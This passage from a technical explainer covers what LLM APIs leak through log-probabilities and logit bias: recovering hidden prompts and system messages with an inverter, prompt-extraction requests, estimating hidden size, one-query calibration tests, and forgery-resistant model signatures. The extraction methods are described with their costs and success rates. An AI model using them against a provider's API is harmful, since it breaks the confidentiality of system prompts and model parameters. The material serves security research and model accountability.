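| PILS, 16 positions | 67,000 | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| PILS, 64 positions | 269,000 | 51.1% | 60.5% |

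With one position, PILS did at least as well as the original inverter on these prompts while using about an eighth as many numbers. The large gains came from reading more positions, and those runs used more numbers than one full distribution contains. PILS could read 21 positions on GPT-3.5 Turbo before it needed more log-probabilities than one full distribution, and seven on Llama 2, which has a smaller vocabulary. The improvement on code prompts from 17 to 60 percent took 32 positions, and using 64 added less than one percentage point.

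The saving also leaves out the cost of training the inverter. The researchers used two million prompts and ran the target models themselves. With top-5 access to an API like GPT-3.5 Turbo's, collecting data for one position in that many prompts would take about 2.3 billion calls. At early-2024 prices, this would cost at least $11,500 for one position and $184,000 for sixteen. An inverter trained on one model also works much worse on others. The Llama 2 inverter scored 38 percent on a measure of shared words when the researchers used it on Mistral 7B, compared with 61 percent for the inverter that reads text.

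Hidden system messages, which providers place before the user's prompt, are also harder to recover. The 64-position version scored 38 and 34 percent for shared words on two collections of these messages, compared with 89 percent on prompts like the training data. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44 percent. Recovering the full distribution at each position wouldn't help, because the remaining tokens add no information.

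Some models will output their prompt if asked. On the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, the best of several ready-made requests recovered 61.5 percent of the code prompts exactly, compared with 48.1 percent for PILS using 32 positions. The researchers picked the best request after seeing the results, so a customer might do worse. None of the requests recovered a prompt exactly from the chat version.

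### Finding the hidden size

As Carlini and colleagues pointed out, a customer who wants only the hidden size can measure any set of more than d tokens for each prompt, barring an unlucky choice of dependent ones. The five-token example with a hidden size of two shows why. For tokens 2, 3 and 4, the two basis outputs and the new output had these log-ratios:

| Token | First basis output | Second basis output | New output |
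|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so only two rows are independent. The customer can therefore tell that the hidden size is two without measuring token 5. Two tokens would have been too few, because the customer couldn't tell from two rows whether a third would be independent. If the measured size equals the number of tokens, the customer should measure more tokens.

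The numbers of prompts and tokens must therefore both exceed d, but neither has to be close to the vocabulary size. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries from about vd/k to d²/k. For v = 100,000, d = 4,096 and k = 5, that is 3.4 million queries instead of 82 million. With the more stable reference-token method, the cost at their prices falls from $512 to about $21, plus a little for the extra prompts and tokens needed to make the drop in singular values visible.

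### Measuring calibration with one query per question

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the statements it gives a 70 percent chance of being true, about 70 percent should be true. Plaud and colleagues showed in September 2026 how to test this with argmax access and one biased query per question.

Their prompt tells the model to answer with one of two tokens, such as A for true and B for false. Only the gap between the two logits matters, since the probability of A among the two is

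S = 1 / (1 + exp(z_B − z_A))

To check whether S is at least a threshold t, the customer adds −log(t/(1 − t)) to A's logit. For t = 0.8, the bias is −1.386. If S is 0.9, A's logit starts 2.197 above B's, so A still wins. If S is 0.7, A's lead is only 0.847, so B wins. Plaud and colleagues ask each question once and combine the replies from many questions, rather than repeating the check with new thresholds to locate S by binary search.

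To estimate the calibration error, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and the questions into equally large groups, each with its own threshold. Suppose that in one group, 40 percent of the statements have S of at least 0.7, and 32 percent meet this threshold and are true. In another group, 25 percent have S of at least 0.8, and 22 percent meet this threshold and are true. If the groups are alike, about 15 percent of all statements fall in the bin between 0.7 and 0.8, and about 10 percent are both in this bin and true. About two thirds of the statements in the bin are therefore true, which is less than the bin's midpoint of 75 percent, so the model is overconfident there. The bin contributes 0.10 − 0.75 × 0.15 = −0.0125, and the estimate is the sum of the absolute contributions of all bins.

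Using separate groups introduces noise. Plaud and colleagues prove that, with a suitable number of bins and a smooth relation between confidence and accuracy, the mean squared error falls at least as fast as N^(−2/5) for N questions. The comparable guarantee with visible probabilities is N^(−2/3). At these rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many questions with one-bit replies and about 32 times as many with probabilities. The errors in their simulations closely followed both rates, but Plaud and colleagues leave open whether a better one-bit method exists.

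A random threshold can also estimate the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. If a statement is true and S is 0.7, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. The customer draws t uniformly between 0 and 1, then records 0 if the model answers A and 2(1 − t) if it answers B. The average over all thresholds is exactly 0.09. The random threshold adds at most 1/3 to the variance for each question, so with 1,000 questions it adds noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.018 to the average. For the logarithmic score, confident mistakes can make the variance very large, but drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1 kept it much lower in simulations.

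The same replies can correct the model's confidence. Temperature scaling divides the gap between the two logits by a single number, chosen to minimise the logarithmic score. Plaud and colleagues tested it on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions converted into true-or-false ones. They hid the probabilities from their method but kept them for comparison. With 1,024 original questions for fitting, their method used one query per example and achieved on average over 98 percent of the improvement available with full probabilities. Binary search needed about five or six queries per example to do as well, and four or five to do as well at estimating the calibration error.

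The method depends on the model giving one of the two allowed answers, and the formulas for scores don't apply in general to questions with more than two allowed answers. It also gives no useful estimate of S for any single question, so a customer who wants to know how confident the model is in one answer still has to search for the gap.

### Identifying the model behind an output

A model's output subspace works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using it to catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence. A hidden prompt doesn't change the signature, but retraining W even slightly does, so a failed match proves little about the model's origin.

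They tested complete outputs, but the algebra requires only slightly more than d values from the suspect output. The extra values test whether the output fits the basis, just as they do when checking for an out-of-date basis, and a few dozen make an accidental match very unlikely. With top-5 access, an investigator who already has W or a basis can check a model with a hidden size of 4,096 in a little over 1,000 calls.

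This linear signature is easy to forge, because anyone who collects a basis of outputs can combine them into new ones that pass the test. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a second constraint that is much harder to copy. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the output layer, which places it on a sphere. The learned scaling and the output matrix then stretch and rotate the sphere into a d-dimensional ellipse. Every output lies on this ellipse, apart from small deviations, while most other points in the output subspace don't.

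Someone who knows the parameters of a model's last layers can check with little computation whether an output came from that model. They solve for the hidden vector from d log-ratios, undo the scaling and see whether the vector has the right length. In tests on four open model families, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even against a slightly earlier version of the same model. The researchers had first moved each output into the other models' subspaces, so the result did not depend on the linear signature. If an API reveals fewer than d values, the check can only show whether an output lies inside or outside a flattened version of the ellipse, which can rule a model out but not confirm it.

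An outsider has to work out the ellipse from points on it. Five points determine an ellipse in two dimensions. In d dimensions, the equation has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. A hidden size of 4,096 therefore requires about 8.4 million outputs, compared with 4,096 for the linear signature. Even if the outsider uses a basis and measures only d tokens per output, the number of queries grows slightly faster than d³. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the paper estimates that the outputs would cost $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $151,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 4,650 as the latter's hidden size.

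Fitting the ellipse is an even bigger obstacle, because the time it takes grows as d⁶. Extrapolating from runs with up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors, the researchers estimated that it would take four years for babbage-002 and more than 16,000 years for a model the size of Llama 3 70B. They warn that these estimates are rough, and they can't rule out a faster way to produce new points on the ellipse. They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes about whether the model produced a harmful output. Someone could still cheat by splicing together genuine outputs from different conversations, so the third party would need other checks.

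Both signatures use probabilities, which few providers now reveal. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) showed that the order of the tokens can be enough to serve as a signature. In the toy model from the first section, the logits of "the", "a" and "fish" are h_1 + h_2, h_1 and h_1 − 2h_2, so "a" ranks between the other two or ties with them for every prompt. Leaving ties aside, the model can produce only 8 of the 24 orders of its four tokens, and an order such as "the", "fish", "a", "Paris" must come from another model. The orders that a real model can produce are a vanishingly small share of all orders.

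To test a ranking, an investigator who has W uses a standard optimisation program to search for a hidden vector that would produce it. The top few tokens aren't enough, because most models can produce almost any short ranking. Of 100 rankings from Pythia-70M, half were impossible for a sister model trained on slightly different data once they included about 370 tokens. One ranking from Olmo 3 8B became impossible for its instruction-trained version at 2,481 tokens, fewer than the model's hidden size of 4,096. The search took about 30 minutes.

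| Signature | What the investigator needs beforehand | What one check needs | What an outsider needs to copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | W or d full outputs | Slightly more than d log-probabilities | d full outputs |
| Ellipse | Parameters of the last layers | About d log-probabilities | d(d + 3)/2 outputs and a very long calculation |
| Ranking | W | The order of the top tokens, about 370 to 2,500 in these tests | No efficient method known from rankings alone |

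The paper proves that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. The proof doesn't settle whether someone could fake a single ranking. It also assumes that the attacker sees only rankings, since log-probabilities would reveal the output subspace directly. Complete rankings also leak an approximate copy of W, so the researchers suggest that providers show at most the top d tokens.

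If an API lets customers ban tokens, they can obtain such a list themselves by banning each top token in turn. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's early-2024 prices, 2,481 calls with a very short prompt would cost just over one cent. But OpenAI's former limit of 300 biased tokens would end the list at 301 tokens. That is enough to exclude an unrelated random matrix, but too few to distinguish most of the closely related models in these tests.
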